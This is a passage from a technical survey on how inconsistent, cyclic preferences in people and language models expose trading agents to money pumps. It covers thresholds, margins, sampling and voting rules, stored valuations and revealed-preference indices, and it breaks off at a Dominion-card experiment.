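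Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated that 51% of the students truly had this cyclic preference, though the estimate is somewhat uncertain because his model fitted this set poorly. He found convincing evidence of cycles in this direction in three of the 11 sets, and their average rate across all the sets was 18%. The paradox thus helped find lotteries that produce cycles but doesn't explain why they do.

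His table of the answers also shows what a threshold would have done if the group had traded as one agent. In the first round, 77% chose Y over X, 75% chose Z over Y and 85% chose X over Z, so a threshold of two-thirds would have allowed every trade in the cycle. These rates add up to 2.37, more than the maximum of 2 for a mixture of rankings. In the second round the rates were 66%, 50% and 59%, and the same threshold would have blocked every trade. The ranking task between the rounds may have made the students more consistent.

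### Do language models switch between rankings?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models' inconsistent choices often come from a mixture of rankings. They tested seven models with public weights on four tasks, each with 50 items. Choosing between two items at a time, the models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in every task several times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

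Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the answers. They ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far each group of three fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Sampling alone produces some shortfall, so they also simulated 1,000 datasets in which the chance of choosing an item depended only on the difference in average win rates. Nearly all the models' shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones.

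The result held within a single prompt and order, so neither wording nor position bias explains it. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

This rules out a single ranking whose noise is the same for every pair, but not one with more noise for some pairs than for others, because that can also violate the strong condition. A violation doesn't have to be a cycle, though Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

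They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with Fechnerian error and trembles. They counted the rankings with a measure that equals 1 when a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. It was above 1.5 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and reached 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas. Technical problems make the numbers from four of the 28 fits less reliable.

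The mixture usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It helped most on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and cities.

Some of the switching was about facts. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking placed it 41st, and two other rankings with a combined weight of 41% placed it third. A trader could exploit this kind of confusion as easily as a conflict of values.

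If these fits were exactly right, an L of 0.9 would prevent cycles of any length, because none of the mixtures has more than five rankings. However, Gemma 4 31B's fit for the car dilemmas has only one ranking, although its answers to those dilemmas failed the single-ranking test under every prompt and order. Something other than switching must explain that failure, perhaps errors specific to certain pairs. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't use their model to distinguish a mixture of rankings from correlated noise.

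A test of moral judgements found less support for mixtures. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two moral violations. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, at six levels of severity. Presenting each pair in both orders gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers read the first token's probabilities directly, so the shares contain no sampling error.

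| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with at least 50% of choices on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking agrees with at least 90% of choices on every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the observed shares | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the 50% requirement in ten of its 12 sets and the 90% requirement in six. In the 24 sets that failed the 50% requirement, an agent that trades whenever a simple majority of its repeated choices agree could trade in a cycle.

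The 90% requirement is stricter than an agreement threshold of 0.9 because a set meets it only if every pair has a clear answer. An agent with a threshold can leave pairs undecided and keep what it has. Most sets failed the 90% requirement, but that doesn't mean cycles would remain at L = 0.9.

For seven options, the mixture bound is 6/7, or about 0.86. It guarantees nothing for the 47 sets that no mixture fits, but many of these may still be safe. In one of them, Llama 4 followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, which makes a cycle impossible at any threshold. An agent can fail the mixture test just by being slightly less decisive about a pair than its other answers imply.

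Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases, so an agent should average its shares over both orders before applying a threshold. Wasson and colleagues show with made-up numbers that averaging can itself create a majority cycle. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 90% in one order, and 20%, 90% and 0% in the other. The majority choices within each order form a consistent ranking, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With a threshold of two-thirds, only the preference for B over C remains.

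Averaging over different offers is riskier. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all 12 sets for each model, the choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though no mixture fitted any of its individual sets. A developer who tested only the pooled shares could conclude that a low threshold was safe when a trader could still find a cycle within one set.

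### What a high threshold refuses

An agent that knows what share of its repeated choices agree makes no random errors, so its threshold costs the same as a margin without noise. The next table assumes logistic noise with s = $2 and exponentially distributed gains that average $2 after the fee.

| Threshold | Equivalent margin | Good trades refused | Value lost | Longest cycle ruled out for any mixture |
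|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0 | 0% | 0% | 2 options |
| 0.67 | $0.76 | 32% | 6% | 3 options |
| 0.75 | $1.21 | 45% | 12% | 4 options |
| 0.90 | $2.42 | 70% | 34% | 10 options |
| 0.99 | $5.07 | 92% | 72% | 100 options |

A threshold of two-thirds or three-quarters loses little of the value of trading here, while 0.99 loses most of it. The loss is larger when the things being traded are hard to compare. If s is $20 for a swap between two very different things, an agent with an L of 0.9 refuses any swap that would gain it less than about $24.

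Ok and Tserenjigmid show how this kind of indecision can persist, using an example adapted from Tversky. Someone who would toss a coin between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome would probably still toss a coin if the Paris trip became $1 cheaper. But they would certainly choose the cheaper Paris trip over the original one. A threshold of one half or more doesn't settle the choice between the cities, but it does prevent the person from swapping the cheaper Paris trip for Rome and then Rome for the original Paris trip, which two coin tosses would allow.

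Sometimes the agent has to choose. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to people's answers to the car dilemmas. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, put children and pregnant women first, while another, with 26%, put doctors and executives first. If people applied these rankings without error, neither answer could get more than 74% on any dilemma where the two conflicted. A three-quarters threshold would never settle such a dilemma, so the car would need another rule.

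A threshold can also block switches that are worth making. Suppose, as before, that each day an agent has one of three equally likely rankings of three things, and values its favourite at $10, the next at $5 and the last at $0. With an L of two-thirds, it never trades and gets an average of $5 a day. If the changes in value are real, switching to the day's favourite for a $1 fee whenever necessary would raise that average to $9.33 after fees, so the agent should count only the choices it would make in that day's circumstances. If the rankings are passing moods, it should count choices across all of them.

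Finally, agreement depends on how large an apparent gain is compared with the noise, so a threshold can miss a small error that the agent makes consistently. One example is the agent whose fixed errors made three trades look like net gains of $0.50, $0.40 and $0.20. With logistic noise and s at $2, it would choose the third trade only 55% of the time, so a threshold of 0.6 would stop the cycle. With s at $0.10, it would choose that trade 97% of the time, and even a threshold of 0.9 would not stop the cycle. A $0.20 margin on the average apparent gain stops the cycle in both cases, so an agent that may have fixed errors should require both a minimum share and a minimum gain.

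## Can an agent sample more instead of widening its margin?

The noisier an agent's choices are, the wider its margin has to be. An agent can therefore use a narrower margin if it reduces the noise by judging each offer several times. Protecting itself this way takes more computing time but loses fewer trades. The calculations below assume that each judgment has a fresh, independent error, unless otherwise noted.

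### Averaging several valuations

Suppose the agent estimates the gain from a trade n times, each time with an independent error of standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add, so the total error has a variance of ns². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², leaving s²/n. The average error therefore has a standard deviation of s/√n. Averaging four estimates halves the noise, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter.

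To accept worthless trades with a negligible fee only 1% of the time, an agent with normal noise and s = $2 needs a margin of 2.33 times the standard deviation that remains after averaging. The table assumes exponentially distributed gains, with good trades worth $2 on average after the fee.

| Valuations per offer | Remaining noise | Margin | Good trades lost | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
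| 1 | $2.00 | $4.65 | 84% | 62% |
| 4 | $1.00 | $2.33 | 65% | 32% |
| 16 | $0.50 | $1.16 | 42% | 12% |
| 64 | $0.25 | $0.58 | 25% | 4% |

The protection against worthless trades is the same in every row, but the gain from extra valuations shrinks quickly. Going from one valuation to four brings in another 60 cents per good offer, so it is worthwhile if each extra valuation costs less than 20 cents. That limit drops to about 3 cents for going from four to 16, and to about a third of a cent for going from 16 to 64. If only one offer in ten is good, the agent still has to value all ten, so each limit is a tenth as large.

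Averaging works less well when the noise has fat tails, because a single enormous error can dominate the average. With the Student's t noise used earlier, an agent needs a margin of 276 s to keep the risk of accepting any of a million worthless offers at 1%. Averaging 15 valuations reduces this to about 46 s. Taking the median of the 15 reduces it to 1.6 s, because the median is far off only if at least eight of the errors are large. With normal noise, an agent needs a slightly wider margin if it uses the median instead of the average, 1.8 s instead of 1.4 s. A language model that writes its valuations in dollars may occasionally get a digit badly wrong, so the median is probably the safer choice.

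### Voting until one answer leads

If each sample gives only a yes or a no, the agent can use sequential voting, where it keeps sampling until one answer leads by k votes. Here k is a number of votes, not logits per dollar as it was earlier.

Say each sample gives the right answer with probability p. Any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is

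p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now swap every right vote in that run for a wrong one, and the reverse. The new run ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. Every winning run has a losing twin with this same ratio, so the overall chances of losing and winning have it too. This gives

chance of the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 90% and a lead of three, the vote is right 99.86% of the time.

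Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 2p − 1 on average. If P is the chance that voting ends on the right answer, the final lead averages kP − k(1 − P), or k(2P − 1). Dividing this by the average gain per vote gives the average number of votes, k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), which is about 3.7 in the example.

When there are only two possible answers, stopping at a fixed lead is also the best rule, as Huang, Ma and Zhou note in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026). With more answers, they found that counting the top two and grouping the rest together works nearly as well as counting each answer separately. On a set of common-sense questions, three language models needed 23% to 32% fewer samples with their rule than with an earlier adaptive one, though the rule was slightly more likely to miss the model's most common answer.

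An agent with a fixed budget of votes can save some too, by stopping once the remaining votes could not change the result. In *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026), this saved 28% to 30% of calls with a budget of 16.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied sequential voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors, and a single one spoils the solution.

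Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. The prompt contained the strategy and the current position, so the model only had to work out the next move and the position after it. They discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled until one answer led by three votes. The system made every move correctly, but it needed at least three responses per move, or more than three million in all.

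The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To complete N steps without error with probability t, k must be at least

ln(t^(−1/N) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

If the error rate is one in a thousand and t is 95%, a million steps need a lead of three and a billion steps need a lead of four. The total number of samples grows in proportion to N × ln N, where N is the number of steps. A higher error rate increases the required lead more than additional steps do. At an error rate of one in ten, a million steps need a lead of eight.

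### Why a vote fails on worthless trades

Every move in the puzzle has a right answer that the model usually finds. But when the agent is offered a worthless trade with a negligible fee, it says yes half the time. With p at one half, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), so the vote also accepts the trade half the time, whatever k is.

Such a vote is also slow. Each vote moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, which raises the square of the lead by one on average. Voting stops when the square reaches k², so it takes k² votes on average. If the required lead is ten, the agent samples about 100 times and is still equally likely to accept or reject. A small fee changes little. With normal noise, s at $2 and a 10-cent fee, the agent accepts 44% of the time when the required lead is three and 31% when it is ten, which takes about 95 votes.

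Voting reduces the noise. With logistic noise, the odds of a yes are e^((d − f − m)/c), where c is the scale of the noise. The vote raises these odds to the power k, which has the same effect as dividing c by k. Averaging would need about k² valuations of every offer to achieve this, whereas voting needs that many only for the closest offers.

For a model that answers in one token, requiring a lead of k votes is equivalent to dividing the sampling temperature by k, which takes no extra samples. So voting is mainly useful when the model reasons first or when its users can't change the temperature.

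Sampling more reduces noise but does not replace a margin, because the trader can lower the fee to match. With logistic noise of scale s = $2 and no margin, the agent loses 31 cents per offer at the trader's best fee. Sampling until one choice leads by ten votes cuts this loss to 3 cents, but it takes about 88 samples per offer, so it saves money only if each sample costs less than about 0.3 cents.

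*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies a more formal method, the sequential probability ratio test, which statisticians use to end clinical trials early. After each sample, the test compares two probabilities of getting the observed votes: one if the top two answers are equally common, and one if one of them is slightly more common. Sampling stops when the ratio of these probabilities is extreme enough. The method used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than taking 40 samples of every question. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points on four of five test sets and rose from 70% to 80% on the fifth, a difference of three problems out of 30.

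With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, however, their test amounts to stopping when one answer leads by three votes. They wanted the test to detect tiny differences and stop quickly, which makes sense when the aim is to find the most common answer. On a worthless trade, it would stop after nine votes on average, and half the time the leading answer would be yes.

### Refusing unless the evidence is strong

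Since the agent can always keep what it has, it can refuse by default and require evidence only to accept. Requiring a larger lead for yes than for no is a poor way to do this. If the agent accepts when yes is a votes ahead and refuses when no is b votes ahead, it accepts a worthless trade with probability b/(a + b). If a one-vote lead is enough to refuse, getting this probability down to 1% requires a 99-vote lead to accept. A trade that the agent favours in 90% of samples would then take about 110 votes, and the agent would still refuse it 11% of the time.

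The agent needs far fewer samples if it requires evidence that the yes-rate exceeds an agreement threshold above one half, such as two-thirds. It can test this with an imaginary series of bets. It starts with $1, multiplies its money by 1.35 after each yes and by 0.3 after each no, and accepts the trade if it ever reaches $100. If the true yes-rate is two-thirds, the bets are fair, because ⅔ × 1.35 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 1. If the yes-rate is lower, the agent loses money on average.

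A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100, no matter how long they play or when they decide to stop. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) explains. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to certify a language model's most common answer while limiting the risk of a false certificate.

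A worthless trade, which gets a yes half the time, has a chance below one in 23,000 of ever reaching $100. An excellent trade passes after 16 straight yeses. A trade that the agent favours in 95% of samples takes about 21 samples to pass, and one favoured in 90% takes about 32. Raising the target to $4,600 keeps the risk of accepting any of a million worthless offers at 1%, but it raises the shortest passing run from 16 yeses to 29. If the agent instead chose only once per offer, with logistic noise and s at $2, it would need a margin of about $20 for the same protection.

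The threshold is a yes-rate of two-thirds, but these bets usually reject a trade whose yes-rate is below 80%, because the agent's money tends to shrink at those rates. In effect, the agent's margin is $1.53 rather than $0.76. Smaller bets would let more trades through but take more samples. Ota and colleagues spread the starting money over bets of several sizes, so they do not need to know the yes-rate in advance.

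An agent can also apply a margin to each vote and keep the symmetric rule. With logistic noise and s at $2, a $1.01 margin makes the agent say yes to a worthless trade in only 29% of samples. Requiring a lead of five votes then cuts acceptance to 1%, after about 11 votes on average. A single choice would need a $5.07 margin to reach the same 1%.

### What refusal costs in practice

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a sampling rule that tracks the gap between the two most common answers. The rule stops early when the gap is clearly large, and declines to answer if it cannot establish a reliable answer within the budget. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 80 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 80 harder ones (MATH), with up to 16 samples per problem.

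| Result | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average samples per question | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Questions declined | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a 16-sample majority on all questions | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Declined questions that the majority would have got right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

On GSM8K, the rule used 22.3% fewer samples than drawing eight every time. Its higher accuracy comes entirely from declining harder questions. On the questions it answered, the rule matched the majority vote with fewer samples, and both got 61 of 65 right on GSM8K and 33 of 40 on MATH. The majority vote also got many of the declined questions right, and for a trading agent those would be missed trades.

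The version in these tests has no proved limit on its errors. In simulations where the top answer was only five percentage points ahead of the next, it rarely answered, but 19% to 37% of its answers were wrong. A trader could exploit these mistakes by repeating a worthless offer. Liu and colleagues also describe a version with proved limits. It made no errors in their simulations, but it needs about 200 samples when the top answer is 80 points ahead and about 2,000 when it is 40 points ahead. They suggest that tests based on betting could reduce the number of samples needed.

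### Storing the first valuation

An agent samples least if it values each thing once, stores the figure and reuses it. Its ranking is then fixed, so fresh noise cannot lead it through a cycle of trades, even with no margin. But storage also makes the first error permanent, so an agent that wrongly refuses a good trade because of a stored figure will refuse it every time.

A trader can profit from the stored errors too, but only once. Suppose 100 things are worth the same, and the agent's errors in valuing them are normal and independent. If s is $2 for a swap, the error in each thing's value has a standard deviation of $1.41. The most overrated of the 100 will look about $3.55 better than it is, so a trader who knows the stored figures can collect about that much in fees by moving the agent up to it. An agent with fresh noise and no margin loses the same amount in about ten offers if the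 trader charges the most profitable fee, and it keeps losing money after that.

The maximum error grows slowly with the number of things to trade, and with 1,000 things the loss is about $4.58. The greater danger is that the trader may rename a thing or describe it slightly differently, so that the agent values it again. The agent has to identify things by something the trader can't alter. It also needs to update its figures when circumstances really change, but if the trader can trigger an update at will, cycles become possible again.

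Storage and averaging work well together, because the agent makes the extra valuations once per thing instead of once per offer. Averaging 16 valuations of each of the 100 things takes 1,600 samples and cuts the trader's one-off profit from $3.55 to 89 cents. When the agent updates a figure, it can add the new valuation to the average instead of replacing the old figure, so that each update changes its ranking less.

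### Errors that more samples leave in place

Averaging more samples cancels only the errors that differ from one sample to the next. The agent whose fixed errors make three trades round a loop look like net gains of $0.50, $0.40 and $0.20 may also have fresh normal noise with s at $2. It then accepts all three in a row 19% of the time with one valuation per decision, and 82% of the time if it averages 100. Averaging leaves this agent less protected because the noise was making it refuse some of the trader's offers.

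Often the samples share only part of their error. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two samples, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that n samples reduce the variance only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. For example, suppose the wording of an offer adds an error with a standard deviation of $1 to every valuation, on top of fresh noise of $2. Then ρ is 0.2, so 16 samples are worth four independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than five.

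Repeated answers from the same language model can be highly correlated. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error rate for the worst-served group of voters.

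Asking several different models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Voting lowers accuracy when a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and has one wrong alternative, sampling until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Majority voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, although average accuracy rose slightly. Taking more samples may not help. In data that Li and Li analysed, the accuracy of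 Llama-3-70B's most common answer on MATH stayed near 60% as the number of samples rose from 16 to 1,024.

The agent can make some shared errors independent by varying how it presents the question. Li and Li gave a small model a word-sorting task and shuffled the input differently for each call. Single answers were about as accurate as before, but the model repeated the same mistakes less often, and the accuracy of the most common answer rose by 21.1 percentage points. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording prompts, because a few of their million steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one step took 18 rounds of sampling.

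In the example with the $1 wording error, 16 samples of one wording leave a standard deviation of $1.12, while one sample from each of 16 wordings leaves $0.56. The agent should write the wordings itself, since a trader would choose the ones that favour the trade.

Rewording cannot remove an error that every wording shares. If such an error can make a trade look up to b better than it is, holding acceptance of worthless trades to 1% under normal noise takes a margin of

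m = b + 2.33 × s/√n

If b is $1 and s is $2, the agent needs a margin of $5.65 with one valuation and $2.16 with 16. The margin stays above $1 no matter how many more valuations the agent takes.

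## How large a margin do measured inconsistencies in language models call for?

The formula m = b + 2.33 × s/√n requires figures for the agent's persistent discrepancies (b) and its noise (s). The most detailed figures come from Ford and colleagues, who asked language models for the same values in two different ways and measured how far the average answers differed. Figures without a named source are calculated.

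### Asking for the same value twice

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of a user, such as someone who prefers a cheap flight but would pay somewhat more for a much shorter one. In an item query, they asked for the most this user would pay for one thing. In an offer-pair query, they named two things with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

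The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $330, switching from X to Y is worth $30 to the user, so the model should answer that Y could cost up to $30 more before the user should prefer X. If it answers $45 instead, the answers disagree by $15. A trader could sell X to the agent for $400, swap it for Y in return for another $75 (the $30 price difference plus the $45), and buy Y back for $460, which leaves the agent $15 poorer.

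The study covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and three types of hotel room, with three user descriptions for each domain. Each model answered each of the 300 queries 15 times, in separate prompts. For every combination of model, domain and user, Ford and colleagues gave each item the dollar value that best fitted the average answers. The remaining misfit consists of persistent discrepancies and the little noise that averaging did not remove.

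The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) misfit in dollars and as a share of the listed price. The last column shows how often the two kinds of query favoured opposite offers by a statistically significant amount.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 8.3% |
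| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 2.1% |

Five of the models were significantly inconsistent in all nine combinations of domain and user, and Qwen in four. Qwen's misfits are no smaller than the others', so it probably passed more tests because its answers were noisier. Ford and colleagues show that if every answer has noise s,

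expected squared misfit = ((Q − r)/Q) × s²/n + average squared discrepancy

where Q is the number of queries, r is the number of item values the fit can adjust, and n is the number of answers per query. For the apartment hunter who mainly wanted a low rent, Qwen's misfit was $67, about what noise alone would produce. With Q = 39, r = 21 and n = 15, that implies an s of about $380, or 16% of the rent. Qwen answered without reasoning first, which may have added to the noise.

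Most of the inconsistency was between the two kinds of query, which implied significantly different gains in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Answers to offer-pair queries were more consistent with one another. When Ford and colleagues compared a direct answer with the sum of two intermediate steps, the two differed significantly in 6% to 69% of cases, and the preferred offer reversed in at most 4.2%.

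The hotel figures are hard to compare with the others. The fit used only three adjustable values for 23 hotel queries, but 19 values for 38 flight queries. The hotel offers also combined every rating with every price, so they included a half-star room at $1,000 a night.

None of the 27,000 answers reached $10,000, so writing out the figures did not produce enormous errors here. But Ford and colleagues chose their wording partly because it avoided out-of-range answers in pilot tests, and they used only one wording for each kind of query. A trader who can reword offers may find larger discrepancies.

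### The weakest step and the average step

The margin needed to guard against a fixed inconsistency depends on whether the trader can only charge fees or can also pay the agent to take a step. Suppose the three steps of a loop always appear to the agent to gain it $12, $3 and $5. The true gains sum to zero, so the $20 total comes entirely from discrepancies.

A trader who only charges fees needs the agent to accept every step, either for free or for a fee. With a $3 margin, the agent refuses the second step even when it is free, which stops the loop. In general, to stop a loop, the margin must be at least as large as the smallest apparent gain in it.

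A trader who can subsidise a step gets round this by paying the agent to take it. With a margin of m, the most the trader can charge for a step with apparent gain g is just under g − m, and a negative figure is a subsidy. Over a loop of n steps, the total is

(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) − n × m

This is positive until m reaches the average apparent gain, here $6.67. With a $5 margin, the trader can charge almost $7 for the first step, pay just over $2 for the second and break even on the third.

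| Margin | Trader's profit per round, fees only | Trader's profit per round, subsidies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $2 | $14 | $14 |
| $3 | $0 | $11 |
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $6.67 | $0 | $0 |

An agent should normally set its margin by the average, because a trader can offer a discount. The €1.73 margin for the Spanish students' lotteries was such an average, a €3.45 loss split over two trades.

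When there are many things to trade, the agent needs a margin at least as large as the highest average over any loop. This turns out to be a measure of how badly a single set of values fits the agent's answers. A margin m stops every subsidised loop exactly when there is some utility function u for which

apparent gain from x to y ≤ u(y) − u(x) + m

for every possible swap. If such a function exists, adding the inequalities round a loop cancels the utilities and leaves a total of at most n × m, so the trader can't profit. If no loop is profitable, we can construct the function by setting u(y) to the highest total of apparent gains minus margins along any route that ends at y. Going round a loop never raises that total, so it has a maximum.

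The misfits that Ford and colleagues measured therefore give a rough minimum for the margin. The researchers chose the values that made the typical misfit as small as possible, and the worst misfit must be at least as large as the typical one. If GPT-5.5 would buy, sell and swap at the figures it gave, it would need a margin of at least about $15 for flights, $52 for apartments and $106 for hotels to stop every subsidised loop. The true minimums are slightly lower because the misfits include some leftover noise, but the worst misfits could require much wider margins.

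A longer loop can cost the agent more without requiring a wider margin. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues divided four gradual changes, such as a larger apartment or a shorter flight, into as many as 16 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the sum of the steps differed from the direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. Closing the loop takes one more trade, so the average per trade was 2.8% of the price with two steps and 2.1% with 16. The highest average per trade for any model was 3.7%, for GPT-OSS 120B with four steps. Some of the growth in the totals is probably leftover noise, which accumulates as more answers are added.

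### Afriat's index and the money pump index

Economists measure inconsistency in shopping data in two ways that correspond closely to these two margins. Suppose a shopper spends $100 a week. In week one, they buy basket A when basket B would have cost $88. In week two, they buy B when basket C would have cost $97, and in week three they buy C when A would have cost $95. Choosing the more expensive basket each time suggests that the shopper prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

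Afriat's efficiency index measures how far every budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If we count a cheaper basket as rejected only when it would have cost less than 97% of the budget, the second purchase no longer reveals a preference for B over C. This breaks the cycle, so the index is 0.97. The 3% reduction matches the smallest saving in the loop, just as a $3 margin stops a trader who only charges fees. If the data contain several cycles, the index depends on the one whose smallest saving is largest.

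*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) defines the money pump index as the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract. If the three weeks' prices keep recurring, a trader can buy each basket when it is cheap and sell it to the shopper for $100 when the shopper wants it. The trader makes $12, $3 and $5 on $300 of spending, so the index is 6.7%, the same as the average saving.

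The difference matters most when one step is a tie. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that Afriat's index can equal 1, the value for perfect consistency, even when the choices are inconsistent, because a revealed preference may involve no saving. If the savings are $12, $0 and $5, for instance, the index is 1, but a trader who pays the shopper a cent to take the second step can still make nearly $17. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random removes this problem with probability one if the shopper always spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on that week's prices and income.

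Money pump indices are positive whenever choices are inconsistent, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly. The mean or median index over all cycles also becomes impractical to compute with large datasets, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment*.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret Afriat's index as a measure of wasted spending. With an index of 0.9, there is a utility function for which the shopper never spends much more than 10% above what the chosen level of utility required. No well-behaved utility function makes the waste materially lower than this in every week. The 10% figure describes the worst purchase, not total spending.

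Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, gives the index another interpretation that links it to Luce's thresholds. Suppose a shopper always notices when one basket is at least λ times as large as another with the same mix of goods. If the shopper buys A when they could have afforded a basket λ times as large as B, that larger basket was not noticeably better than A. But it was noticeably better than B, so A must truly be better than B. These true preferences cannot form a cycle.

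The enlarged basket is affordable exactly when B costs no more than 1/λ of the budget, which is the test used in Afriat's index. Dziewulski proves that the index equals 1/λ for the smallest λ that fits the data. An index of 0.97 therefore corresponds to a threshold of about 3.1%. The threshold can differ between baskets, so the preferences form an interval order, which is more general than a semiorder.

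Dziewulski applied this result to an earlier experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each divided 25 budgets between two risky assets. The average index was 0.881. The median threshold was 7.5%, but a tenth of the participants needed 48% or more. Some people therefore chose so inconsistently that a margin based on their threshold would block most trades.

Many inconsistencies can add up to only small losses. Echenique and colleagues found many inconsistencies in households' food purchases, but most had a small money pump index. After allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

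### What the indices show for language models

Language models have scored very well on Afriat's index. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that the average index was above 0.997 in all four, which corresponds to a threshold of at most 0.3%. GPT's choices were more consistent than those of human subjects. Its scores changed little with the amount of randomness but did change with the language that framed the choices.

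An index of 0.997 does not justify a margin of 0.3% for a trading agent. As Andrews notes, these tests involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limits the opportunities for inconsistency. The model also answered the same kind of question each time, but Ford and colleagues found most of their discrepancies between different kinds of question, and a trader can choose how to frame each step.

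Later studies have tested more models, but their findings differ. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving models personas, such as occupations, changed their preferences but not their rationality. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialist personas, such as a biotechnology expert, made models substantially less consistent. Andrews also cites 2026 work by Tak and colleagues in which models violated the standard axioms of choice less often when they used more reasoning tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

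We found no Afriat or money pump index for models released in the second half of 2026. A developer would have to calculate one for their own agent, using the kinds of offers it will receive. Andrews argues that this is easier with models than with people, because models can answer many invented choice problems cheaply.

### Cycles without sampling noise

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for cycles at temperature zero, where sampling noise cannot cause them. They drew 50 random sets of six cards from Dominion, a deck-building game, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have from every pair in each set.

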